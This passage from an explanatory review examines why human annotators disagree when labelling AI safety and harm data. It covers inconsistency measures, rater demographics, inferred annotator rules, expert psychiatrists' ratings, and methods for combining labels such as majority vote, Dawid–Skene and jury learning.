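| **Each person is inconsistent** | Shared errors, or a change in values over time | The item is ambiguous or difficult, or the work is poor |

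To test the grid, two researchers read the items and labelled each one subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They agreed poorly, with an agreement score of 0.26 for the offensive-language items, and their final labels did not explain where the items fell on the grid. The grid's diagnosis may be wrong, or the researchers may have been unable to recognise ambiguity.

In a smaller experiment for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between pairs of personalised responses, the kind of judgement that reward models use, and made the same comparisons again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Judgements of "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers kept only "much better" judgements for testing their models. This supports Anthropic's decision to drop its annotators' weakest preferences, though people may be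 more consistent when judging harm than personalisation.

### Four kinds of response

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether an answer expresses a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. The paper draws on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which people's answers to the same political questions were only weakly correlated from one interview to the next. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative.

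The answers are sorted into four kinds. The examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies out of 100. Each example shows scores that one person gave to the same exchange.

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference | A greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
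| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real view, which may not be settled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

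Constructed preferences can still have value. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn, and the Bradley–Terry model would treat it as one. They object that the same formula also treats a non-attitude as a weak preference, although there is nothing to learn from it. The formula also cannot distinguish either case from an annotator who reacts to the wording.

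Researchers classified 44 cases in which the same person had given the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences, four to be artefacts and one to be a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they selected only inconsistent answers, these counts do not show how common each kind is among annotations in general.

The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' own judgement. They called an answer a non-attitude when they could not think of a preference that would explain it, which helps explain why all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were classified this way. But PRISM participants scored replies within conversations, and an identical exchange may have followed different messages. Someone who gave "You're welcome!" 100 points once and 50 another time may have been thinking about the advice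 that came before it.

### Harm ratings of similar prompts

To study harm, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so they used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings. It found seven pairs, and the researchers judged three of them to be equivalent requests in different words.

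| Subject of both prompts | Average ratings | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| The education of executives at Goldman Sachs | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app by reverse-engineering it | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding the safety controls of a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One person gave 100 to one reactor prompt and 0 to the other. The overall figure depends heavily on which pairs were in the dataset. Almost everyone rated the Goldman Sachs questions close to zero, which left little room for the ratings to differ, and without those questions the share rises to 23%.

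A single researcher judged the pairs equivalent, and two of those judgements are debatable. One reactor prompt mentions ignoring alarms and asks for a rapid increase in reactivity. The other mentions suppressing automatic shutdown and asks for maximum power, which might sound more like an engineering problem. Their average ratings differ by 14.9 points, so annotators as a group saw a difference, whether or not they should have. The reverse-engineering prompts had almost the same average rating, but only one includes a statement that the researcher will not exploit the weaknesses.

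Annotators also rate prompts rather than responses, so they have to imagine a model's reply, and may imagine a vague answer to one reactor prompt and a precise one to the other. Someone who compares two finished responses does not have to guess, so their judgements could be steadier.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that 35.7% of all similar pairs in PluriHarms received ratings at least 15 points apart. This is a poor measure of inconsistency, because more than half of those comparisons were between prompts that the researchers thought deserved different ratings. In one such pair, both prompts were about gaining children's trust online, but one specified children under 12 and the other specified teenagers.

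Ghafouri and colleagues examined pairs of prompts in which they thought one was clearly worse. In 7.9% of 392 comparisons, annotators rated the supposedly milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points. One person gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. These ratings are hard to explain by wording alone, and the researchers acknowledge that the person may have misread the scale.

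### Are inconsistent annotators more permissive?

In the study, annotators in the less consistent half gave prompts harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than those in the more consistent half. If inconsistency does lower harm ratings, unreliable answers make a dataset more lenient as well as noisier.

Ghafouri and colleagues call a person consistent if they give similar ratings to different prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, then divided this by the variance they would expect if they grouped the same person's ratings at random. A lower ratio means the person was more consistent, and calculating it doesn't require anyone to rate a prompt twice.

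The measure can penalise an annotator for making careful distinctions. Suppose two people rate five prompts about violence and five harmless prompts, and both give every harmless prompt 0. The first gives every violent prompt 100, while the second gives them 40, 60, 70, 80 and 100 because some are worse than others. The first person's ratings do not vary within the violence theme, so their ratio is 0. The second person's variance is 400 within the theme and about 1,400 across all ten prompts, so their ratio is about 0.3.

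The second person therefore counts as less consistent and has a lower average rating, 35 against 50, although neither person has contradicted themselves. Because the scale stops at 100, someone who rates most harmful prompts near the top has less room to vary than someone who uses the middle. High ratings and apparent consistency would therefore be somewhat linked even if every annotator were perfectly reliable.

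As checks, Ghafouri and colleagues varied how similar two prompts had to be, adjusted the threshold for inconsistency to each person's usual spread, and tested whether demographic or psychological traits predicted the ratio. The traits barely predicted it. None of these checks separates inconsistency from strictness. The researchers could do that by comparing people with the same average rating, or by repeating some prompts to see whether lenient annotators change their answers more often.

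The researchers also simulated filtering annotators by this ratio. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and recorded whether most of them rated it above 50. According to the main text, removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The appendix reports 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is about 11%. The 18.6% figure may combine the two counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%.

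If one half of the annotators rates prompts 13 points higher than the other, some verdicts will inevitably flip, because prompts near 50 will move to the other side of it. The simulation shows that the choice of annotators affects the verdicts, but not that filtering makes them better. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering would improve a reward model. A developer who used this filter as a quality check might just be choosing stricter annotators.

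### Building repeats into data collection

Repeating items tests each annotator's consistency more directly, and it need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, preferably in a later session and with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each would add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

One recommendation is to give each annotator at least 15 to 20 repeated items. That is enough to catch someone who answers at random, but not to rank careful annotators. If an annotator's true self-agreement is 75%, the measured rate from 20 repeats could easily be from about 55% to 95%. With 100 repeats, the range narrows to roughly 67% to 83%.

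When repeating a comparison, a developer could also swap the order of the two responses. An annotator who always picks the response on the left would look perfectly consistent on an exact repeat, but would contradict themselves if the order were swapped.

### Consistent annotators who mean different things

Suppose one annotator thinks a response is harmful if it could help someone do damage, and another thinks it is harmful if it would upset a reader. Of the 100 responses they both judge, ten are both useful to an attacker and upsetting, five are only useful to an attacker, five are only upsetting, and 80 are neither.

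The two annotators agree on 90 responses, and Cohen's kappa is 0.61, higher than in Anthropic's red-teaming study. Both could give the same answers if asked again a month later. The data would look good by every measure described so far, even though the two annotators would mean different things by "harmful". Their ten disagreements would look like ordinary noise or a difference in values.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks cannot detect this problem, because each annotator reports a real and stable judgement. Adding more annotators may not help either. If most of them think harm means offence, a reward model trained on their majority vote will penalise upsetting language but not calm, practical instructions for hurting a neighbour.

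A detailed statistical analysis can reveal patterns in disagreement. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found in its case study that disagreement came mainly from stable differences between annotators, and that certain pairs of annotators regularly agreed or regularly disagreed with each other. This pattern would be expected if annotators used different definitions, but it could also arise if they shared a definition and held different values.

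Written criteria make annotators agree more, though they may also change what the labels measure. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) compared labels for toxic language that annotators gave with and without written criteria. Agreement between two sets of labels was highest when both were made with criteria, lower when neither was, and lowest when only one was. The last result suggests that the criteria had given annotators a different idea of toxicity.

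Researchers have to ask annotators for more than a label to find out what they mean by harm. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they interpret the criteria, and testing whether some items work differently for different groups of people. In the example above, a developer could ask both annotators why they labelled ten of the responses differently. One would talk about what an attacker could do with the response, and the other about how it would feel to read it.

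## Why annotators disagree about harm

Two annotators may disagree because one looks for danger and the other for offence, and nobody told them which kind of harm to judge. A clearer definition might settle their disagreements. It would not help an annotator who misread the task, or two people who share a definition but weigh the same risk differently. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates these three sources of disagreement because each calls for a different remedy.

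| Source | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake about the task | An annotator marks a safe reply as unsafe because the user's message was offensive | Train annotators and check their work |
| Unclear policy | A policy bans "offensive language" but does not mention quotations in a history lesson | Rewrite the policy |
| Different values | Two annotators understand the policy and still disagree about what is harmful | Decide whose view counts |

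### Where unclear policy shades into different values

Suppose a policy forbids explaining how to make a toxic gas. One annotator thinks a warning about mixing bleach breaks this rule because it names the ingredients, and another thinks a warning is not an explanation. The developer can add an exception for safety warnings, but that requires deciding that preventing accidents matters more than the little help a malicious user might get, and the annotators may have disagreed about that very judgement.

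Oesterling and colleagues make the same point about a published principle that a model should "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is vague, but any clarification would favour some people's understanding of those values over others'.

If annotators agree after a developer rewrites the instructions, their agreement does not show why they disagreed before. An annotator who considers protest a civic duty can still follow the BeaverTails instruction to mark encouragement to join demonstrations as unsafe. To find out whether the new instructions cleared up a misunderstanding or made annotators apply a rule they disagree with, the developer would have to ask them whether they agree with the rule as well as whether they can follow it.

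### DICES: the same conversations, rated by 123 people

Most datasets have three to five annotators per item, which is too few to tell whether a disagreement follows any pattern. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has far more. In the smaller of its two sets, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe.

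Raters judged the chatbot's last reply by answering 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political statements and breaches of policy. A single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe". The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the ratings from the remaining 104 people, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

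In-house safety experts also labelled the conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. The experts also write the guidelines for such ratings, so they may have recognised policy breaches that ordinary raters missed. The gap therefore does not show that the public is more tolerant of harm.

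Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, discuss a conversation in which the user wrote "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Sixty-one raters called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. "Unsafe" was chosen by 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters. The researchers suggest that generations of racial violence made Black raters more sensitive to the reference.

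That is plausible, but the other two sources of disagreement could also have affected the ratings of this conversation. Some raters may have judged the user's line instead of the reply. Others may have been unsure whether a cheerful answer that misses the reference counts as approval. The comparison also involves only 23 Black and 25 White raters, and among 350 conversations a few would show a gap that wide by chance.

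### What demographic groups explain

Homan and colleagues combined both sets to look for patterns across all 1,340 conversations and 252 raters from the United States and India. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations did. East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either gender to choose an answer other than "safe". They also report a strong effect of age, but the paper's text and a figure caption give opposite directions for it.

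A statistical model that used only the identities of the rater and the conversation explained 58.8% of the variance in the ratings. Adding demographic traits and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. The first model already included a baseline for each rater, which captures any steady effect of that person's background. This left little for the traits to explain, so the small increase doesn't show that demographics hardly matter.

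Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, looked at whether members of a group agree with one another more than they agree with everyone else:

group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else.

In the smaller DICES set, agreement (measured like Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.218 among White men and 0.173 between White men and other raters. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an index of 1.26. For Asian women the figures were 0.073 and 0.134, an index of 0.54, so they agreed with other raters more than with one another. Grouping raters by age or gender alone showed no significant pattern. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, only the White men's index remained significant, and only nine of the 104 raters were White men.

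Even Latine women, the group that agreed most, had an alpha of only 0.238, so a person's demographic group is a poor predictor of how they will rate a given conversation. Aroyo and colleagues found the most agreement among Latine raters when they used alpha, but among White raters when they counted how many people gave the most common answer. White men chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", which raises raw agreement but not alpha. The pattern also changes with the task. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), a similar analysis of image safety, Black raters had the highest index, at 1.11.

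Groups of raters may judge harm differently for reasons other than their values. If older raters had used chatbots less, for example, they might more often have misunderstood which message to judge. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from rater error and poor task design.

### Inferring each annotator's rules from their labels

Asking annotators to explain every label is expensive, and people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues therefore try to infer the reasons from the labels. Their Annotator Policy Models take three steps:

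1. **Detect concepts in the text.** The researchers had GPT-4o list safety-related words and phrases in BeaverTails, then merged similar ones into 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". For DICES they built a separate list that includes behaviour, such as "model: asks a follow-up question". A language model then marked which concepts each conversation contained.
2. **Fit simple rules to each annotator's labels.** A rule is a combination of concepts. If a text matches any of an annotator's rules, the model predicts "unsafe", and otherwise it predicts "safe".
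3. **Compare the rule sets.** Software lists the rules that fit one annotator but not another.

Suppose one annotator's labels fit the rule "names a toxic gas AND lists its ingredients", while another's fit "lists ingredients AND the user wants to hurt someone". Comparing the rules would show that the first annotator objects to the information itself and the second to giving it to a user with bad intentions, so only the first would mark the bleach warning as unsafe.

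To check the method, the researchers created two artificial annotators by telling GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one case and drugs as safe in the other. The rules fitted to the annotator that accepted weapons relied on drug concepts, and those fitted to the annotator that accepted drugs relied on weapon concepts.

Oesterling and colleagues compared each DICES rater's rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters had marked conversations as unsafe because the user said something harmful, even when the chatbot replied safely. Oesterling and colleagues classify this as a mistake about the task, but the instructions may have contributed to it. Aroyo and colleagues describe most of the questions as checking whether "the conversation" contains something harmful, although raters were supposed to assess only the chatbot's last reply. If raters saw similar wording, they could reasonably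 have judged the whole conversation.

Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts had labelled such deflection as safe, but these raters thought that ignoring an offensive remark amounted to accepting it. Some raters also considered friendly follow-up questions harmful because they invite the user to say more about a harmful topic.

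Oesterling and colleagues attribute both disputes to unclear policy. A developer could settle the dispute over deflection with one sentence of policy, but to write it they would have to decide whether letting a bigoted remark pass is itself a harm, which is a question of values.

The researchers also fitted rules to the majority label within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot replied kindly, then asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The researchers do not claim that belonging to a group causes such differences.

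### What the rules leave out

Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the rules show what annotators disagree about but not why. Two people whose labels fit the same rule about deflection might have different reasons, such as a belief that bigotry needs an answer or a worry that the user will carry on.

A rule can also fit the labels without describing anyone's reasoning. One rule that distinguished college-educated raters from those with less education required false claims presented as true, coordinated misinformation, a user discussing a possible action, and a model refusing to comply. It picked out a conversation in which the chatbot seemed to give medical advice by suggesting tea for a cough. Hardly anyone would describe the problem with that reply in those terms. With only 350 conversations, a rule may rest on very few examples, and it can use only concepts on the list.

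The rules also varied in accuracy, matching the labels of five AI annotators on 71% to 83% of held-out BeaverTails items. For one annotator, they caught only 47% of the items it had labelled unsafe.

The AI annotators also disagreed with one another. Each pair labelled 10–20% of the items differently, which all came from the BeaverTails category for drugs, weapons and banned substances. Some of this disagreement is probably due to ambiguity in the word "unsafe", since models have no fatigue or upbringing to explain it, though small models also make plain errors. Oesterling and colleagues estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if different people relabelled BeaverTails, assuming that people disagree at least as much as these models do and that the rest of the dataset resembles this category.

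### PluriHarms: how much do annotators' traits explain?

PluriHarms, the set of harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues used to study consistency, has a finer scale than DICES and far more information about each rater. Li, Mire and colleagues (*PLURIHARMS*, 2026) had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, ranging from harmless to plainly harmful, and then selected 150 prompts with an emphasis on borderline cases. The same 100 people in the United States rated every selected prompt from 0 to 100, imagining that an AI assistant would answer it helpfully and accurately. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with trafficking children marked the top.

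The researchers recorded ten demographic traits, such as age, education and politics, and 21 psychological measures, such as empathy and moral priorities. They also scored each prompt for the harmful actions, effects and values it involved. They then used separate statistical models to estimate how much of the variance in ratings each kind of information could explain.

| Information used | Share of variance explained |
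|---|---|
| Features of the prompt | 27.3% |
| Annotators' traits | 2.3% |
| Annotators' traits and interactions between traits | 6.9% |

People who had seen more toxic content online tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones. Some traits mattered mainly in combination. For instance, political differences in ratings were larger among people with more experience of online toxicity.

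The prompts ranged from harmless to appalling, so much of the variance is between prompts, and no fact about the annotators could explain it. Li and colleagues point out that this limits the share that annotators' traits can explain. The 2.3% therefore doesn't prove that the rest of the disagreement is noise.

Traits alone can also predict only whether someone gives higher or lower ratings overall. Suppose Alice always gives 20 to prompts about weapons and 80 to prompts about drugs, and Bob does the reverse. They consistently disagree by 60 points on every prompt, but traits would explain none of the variance because both average 50.

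Interactions between traits and prompt features could reveal a pattern like this if someone had measured the trait that separates Alice from Bob. Li and colleagues found several such interactions, all small. A model with prompt features, traits and their interactions explained about 30% of the variance, so the traits they measured are poor predictors of who will object to what.

An annotator's own ratings predict their other ratings better than the group's average ratings do. When GPT-5 was given 100 of one annotator's ratings, it predicted that annotator's other 50 with an average error of 19.5 points. When it was given the group's average ratings instead, the error was 25.6 points. Random noise in one set of ratings would not help to predict another, so some of the disagreement must be stable. This stable part may not all come from differences in values, because GPT-5 could also have learned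 rating habits, such as avoiding the ends of the scale. The remaining error includes each annotator's own inconsistency.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Expertise should settle factual disputes, such as whether a recipe for a toxic gas would work, but it is less clear whether it settles disagreements about acceptable risk. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies from four language models to invented users with mental health problems.

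The psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, using a rubric that described every point on the scale. Before scoring, they spent 90 minutes going through the rubric and discussing practice ratings. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha and with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the replies. By convention, an intraclass correlation below 0.40 indicates poor agreement.

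| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |

Agreement on the other three factors was also poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and least about replies concerning ADHD.

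In interviews, Experts A, B and C described different priorities. Expert A first considered whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether it would lead the user to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make someone close the chat. Expert C focused on the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot cannot see. Expert C also gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. For Expert A, it was enough for the reply to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy.

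Alpha for boundaries is negative because the experts used different parts of the scale. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while Expert A mostly gave higher scores. If one person always gave 4 and another always gave 2, they would never agree, whereas scores drawn at random from the two sets combined would match about half the time, so alpha would fall below zero. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative figure as meaning that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, others scored it low. But Expert C's scores varied so little that they could hardly move in the opposite direction to Expert A's.

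Such differences in strictness affect the "safe" and "unsafe" labels that a cost model needs more than they affect preference labels. If one psychiatrist scored every reply two points lower than another did, both would still rank any two replies the same way, so their preference labels would match. But they could disagree about whether many of the replies were safe.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help. The psychiatrists had already practised together, they understood the rubric, and there is no objective test for a good reply. Longer discussion might just press them to conform. Still, the dispute over boundaries looks much like the result of an unclear policy. Adding a rule to the rubric on whether replies must disclose that they come from an AI would probably raise agreement, but it would also impose either Expert A's standard or Expert C's.

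The study also used only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it cannot show how common these disagreements are. Each psychiatrist rated every reply only once, so the researchers could not measure how consistent each one's ratings were. The direction of the harm scale is unclear too. The paper first says that 5 is the best score on every factor, but later that higher scores mean more harm. Expert C's high harm scores could therefore mean that this psychiatrist considered the replies either more or less dangerous than the other two did.

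Experts can agree closely in other settings. In an image-safety dataset that *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) analyses, five experts used guidelines to rate each pair of prompt and image, and on average 4.09 of them gave the same rating. This figure is not corrected for chance agreement, and judging an image may be easier than judging a reply to someone in distress. Still, it suggests that shared guidelines can increase agreement more than a shared profession can.

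### How much disagreement is avoidable?

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, accept that people can reasonably disagree on tasks that draw on their beliefs and experience, such as identifying sexist language. But they argue that annotators also make mistakes on these tasks, so researchers should not assume that every disagreement reflects a difference in viewpoint. They recommend giving annotators clear instructions, practice rounds with feedback, and tasks short enough not to tire them. They also recommend a pilot study in which researchers examine each disagreement before collecting the full dataset.

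Careless work can lower agreement considerably. If 15% of annotators answered at random, about the share that Aroyo and colleagues removed from DICES, only 72% of pairs (0.85²) would consist of two careful annotators. If careful annotators had an alpha of 0.50 among themselves, the whole group's alpha would be about 0.36.

Better procedures have also reduced disagreement. BeaverTails annotators agreed more after the researchers split the task into two stages, and Sparrow's annotators agreed more about specific rules than about harm in general. Clearer instructions could probably also have prevented the disagreement caused by the DICES raters who judged the wrong message.

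Better procedures have not removed all the disagreement, though. Even without the 19 unreliable raters, alpha within each racial group in DICES was only between 0.145 and 0.215. The psychiatrists had clear descriptions, practice and feedback, but still applied different standards.

Kraus and Kroll warn against pursuing agreement too hard. They describe how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, defined television violence so tightly that their annotators agreed closely. The resulting labels put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept. For subjective tasks, Kraus and Kroll prefer relying on people's ordinary understanding of a concept to defining it exhaustively.

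That advice conflicts with rewriting the policy whenever annotators disagree. The right choice depends on what the labels are for. Developers who want a model to follow a fixed rule, such as never explaining how to build a bomb, can define the rule tightly and treat departures from it as errors. But if they want to learn what users consider harmful, they would lose that information by telling annotators what counts as harm.

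## Combining several people's judgements into one label

A developer who lets annotators use their own idea of harm still has to combine their different answers into a label a model can learn from. For example, five people might rate how harmful one response is from 0 to 100. Three see little harm (10, 15 and 20) and two see grave harm (95 and 100). The developer counts a response as unsafe at 50 or above.

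| Rule | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's answer | Any of the five ratings | Safe or unsafe, depending on who answers |
| Majority vote | Three of five below 50 | Safe |
| Median | 20 | Safe |
| Mean | 48 | Safe, by 2 points |
| Unsafe if anyone says so | Two of five at 50 or above | Unsafe |
| Soft label | 40% unsafe | No single verdict |

### What the simple rules assume

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes a basic version of RLHF in which one person ranks the responses to each prompt. This is cheap, and it does little damage if annotators are interchangeable and their mistakes average out over thousands of similar items. But if annotators hold different values, the label depends on who happens to be assigned the prompt. The response above has a 40% chance of being labelled unsafe,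 and the dataset would not show that other people disagreed.

Majority vote works well when a question has a right answer and people make independent mistakes. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. When people disagree about values, there may be no right answer, and a developer who uses majority vote is adopting the larger group's view.

The median depends only on the order of the ratings. The two highest could fall from 95 and 100 to 21 and 22 without changing it, so it does not reflect how grave the harm seemed to those two raters. The mean does, but using it assumes that a 95 from one person means the same as a 95 from another. Changing a single rating could also change the label here. If the person who gave 20 had given 35, the mean would have been 51 and the label "unsafe".

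Annotators can shift a mean by exaggerating. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two people think a response deserves 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. If the third person reports 0 instead, the mean falls from 5 to 4, closer to that person's real view, while the median stays at 6. Paid annotators rarely know how a developer will combine their answers, so exaggeration is probably a bigger risk in public consultations than in ordinary labelling.

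Labelling a response unsafe if any annotator objects makes sense when missing a harm is much worse than raising a false alarm, or when one annotator may notice something the others overlook, such as a recipe that would work. But adding annotators makes the rule stricter, just as adding harm categories does. If each annotator independently flags 5% of safe responses by mistake, at least one of twenty annotators will flag about 64% of them.

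A soft label keeps the share of annotators who gave each answer, on the assumption that the split is worth learning. If two of five annotators call a response harmful, the label is 0.4. If a cost model like the one in *Safe RLHF* learned from this label alone, its best estimate of the cost would be ln(0.4 / 0.6), or −0.41, which is slightly below zero and so counts as safe. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) object in *Jury Learning* that a percentage does not show who disagrees or why. The 40% could be two careless people, or the only two raters who belong to the group that the response insults.

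### Weighting annotators by estimated reliability

More accurate annotators' answers should arguably count for more, but accuracy is hard to measure when nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) solved this problem for patient records in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, and researchers now use their method on labels from online workers.

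The method estimates the right answers and the annotators' error rates together. Suppose five annotators label 100 responses. Three of them count only practical danger as harm, while the other two also count offensive language. All five call the same 10 responses harmful and the same 70 harmless. The other 20 are offensive but of no use to an attacker, so the annotators vote 3–2 for "harmless" on each.

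1. **Guess the labels.** One way to start is with the share of votes, which gives each disputed response a 40% chance of being harmful.
2. **Estimate each annotator's error rates.** On that guess, 18 responses are harmful (10 plus 40% of 20) and 82 are harmless. Each of the three lenient annotators flagged only 10 of the 18, so they seem to miss 44% of harmful responses. Each of the two strict annotators flagged the equivalent of 12 of the 82 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 15%.
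3. **Recalculate the labels.** For a disputed response, "harmful" gets a weight of 0.18 × 0.444³ = 0.0158, because three people must have missed the harm. "Harmless" gets 0.82 × 0.146² = 0.0176, because two people must have raised a false alarm. The chance that the response is harmful is 0.0158 / (0.0158 + 0.0176), or 47%.
4. **Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.** The chance rises to 62%, then 84%, and finally to almost 100%.

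The method therefore labels all 20 disputed responses harmful, even though most annotators judged each one not harmful, and it estimates that the lenient annotators miss two thirds of all harmful responses. The annotators disagreed because they used different definitions of harm, not because any of them made a mistake. The method can't represent this because it assumes that each response has one true label and that annotators make errors independently of one another.

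The labels for the disputed responses also depend on how many plainly dangerous responses the dataset contains, which should have no bearing on whether offensive language counts as harm. If all five annotators had agreed on 60 harmful responses and 20 harmless ones, the same calculation would have labelled the 20 disputed responses harmless.

The method has advantages when questions do have right answers. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which two of three annotators choose a category, yet its estimated probability is only 11% because those two often choose it wrongly. Random answers have no effect on the result, but answers from someone who is consistently too strict can still be informative. In their case study of word meanings, the method gave confident labels for most items, including many on which trained annotators had agreed poorly.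 These labels cost less than half as much as labels produced by the conventional approach.

Judgements of acceptable risk fit less easily with the idea of one true label. In *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments*, Wilson, Williams and colleagues (1980), including Skene, had ten anaesthetists judge from the data of 200 patients whether each was fit for surgery. They found clusters of anaesthetists who agreed well with one another, and also estimated each patient's "true" category (their quotation marks). The clusters could mean that some groups of doctors accept more risk than others, which is not obviously an error.

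For the five ratings at the start, the chance that the response is unsafe depends heavily on the annotators' estimated error rates. If 30% of all responses are harmful and every annotator is right 80% of the time, the chance is 10%. It rises to 84% if the three low raters miss half of all harm and falsely flag 5% of safe responses, while the two high raters miss 10% of harm and falsely flag 10% of safe responses.

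### Choosing a jury

Jury learning assumes that people disagree and that a developer has to decide whose views count. Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4, with five ratings for each comment. They trained a model to predict how each person would rate a new comment. A developer then fills a jury of, say, 12 seats by specifying characteristics such as gender, race or political affiliation. Software draws 100 juries that fit the specification, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages.

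Suppose the two people who gave 95 and 100 belong to a group that the response insults, the other raters do not, and more people from either group would rate it much as their fellow members did. If the insulted group gets five of the 12 seats, the average rating is 49.4 and the response counts as safe. With six seats, the average is 56.3 and the response counts as unsafe.

Gordon and colleagues asked online community moderators to design their own juries. In the 16 juries analysed, the share of non-White members was 2.9 times that among the original annotators. On average, a jury's verdict differed from a standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments, mostly ones that had divided the original annotators more than usual. The researchers did not compare the moderators' juries with one that matched the original annotators, so some of these differences may have come from the new prediction model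 rather than the choice of jurors.

The model's accuracy suggests that reserving a jury seat for a Black woman, for example, does rather little to predict how that juror will vote. On the scale from 0 to 4, the standard classifier missed an individual's rating by 0.90 points on average. Information about the person's demographic groups reduced the error to 0.81, and information about the individual reduced it to 0.61. The small improvement from group information fits the weak effects of demographic traits in PluriHarms.

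Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could choose a racist jury, and that a company could use juries to avoid blame for its own decisions. They recommend publishing the composition of each jury. Even then, the jurors would not have read the comment, because the software only predicts their ratings of it.

### Three rules, three annotators and no agreement on which one is broken

All these methods combine people's answers to a single question. When annotators answer several questions, the developer also has to decide whether to combine the answers across people or across questions first. In the table, a response is unsafe if it breaks any of three rules.

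| | No threats | No insults | No dangerous advice | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Broken | Kept | Kept | Unsafe |
| Annotator 2 | Kept | Broken | Kept | Unsafe |
| Annotator 3 | Kept | Kept | Broken | Unsafe |
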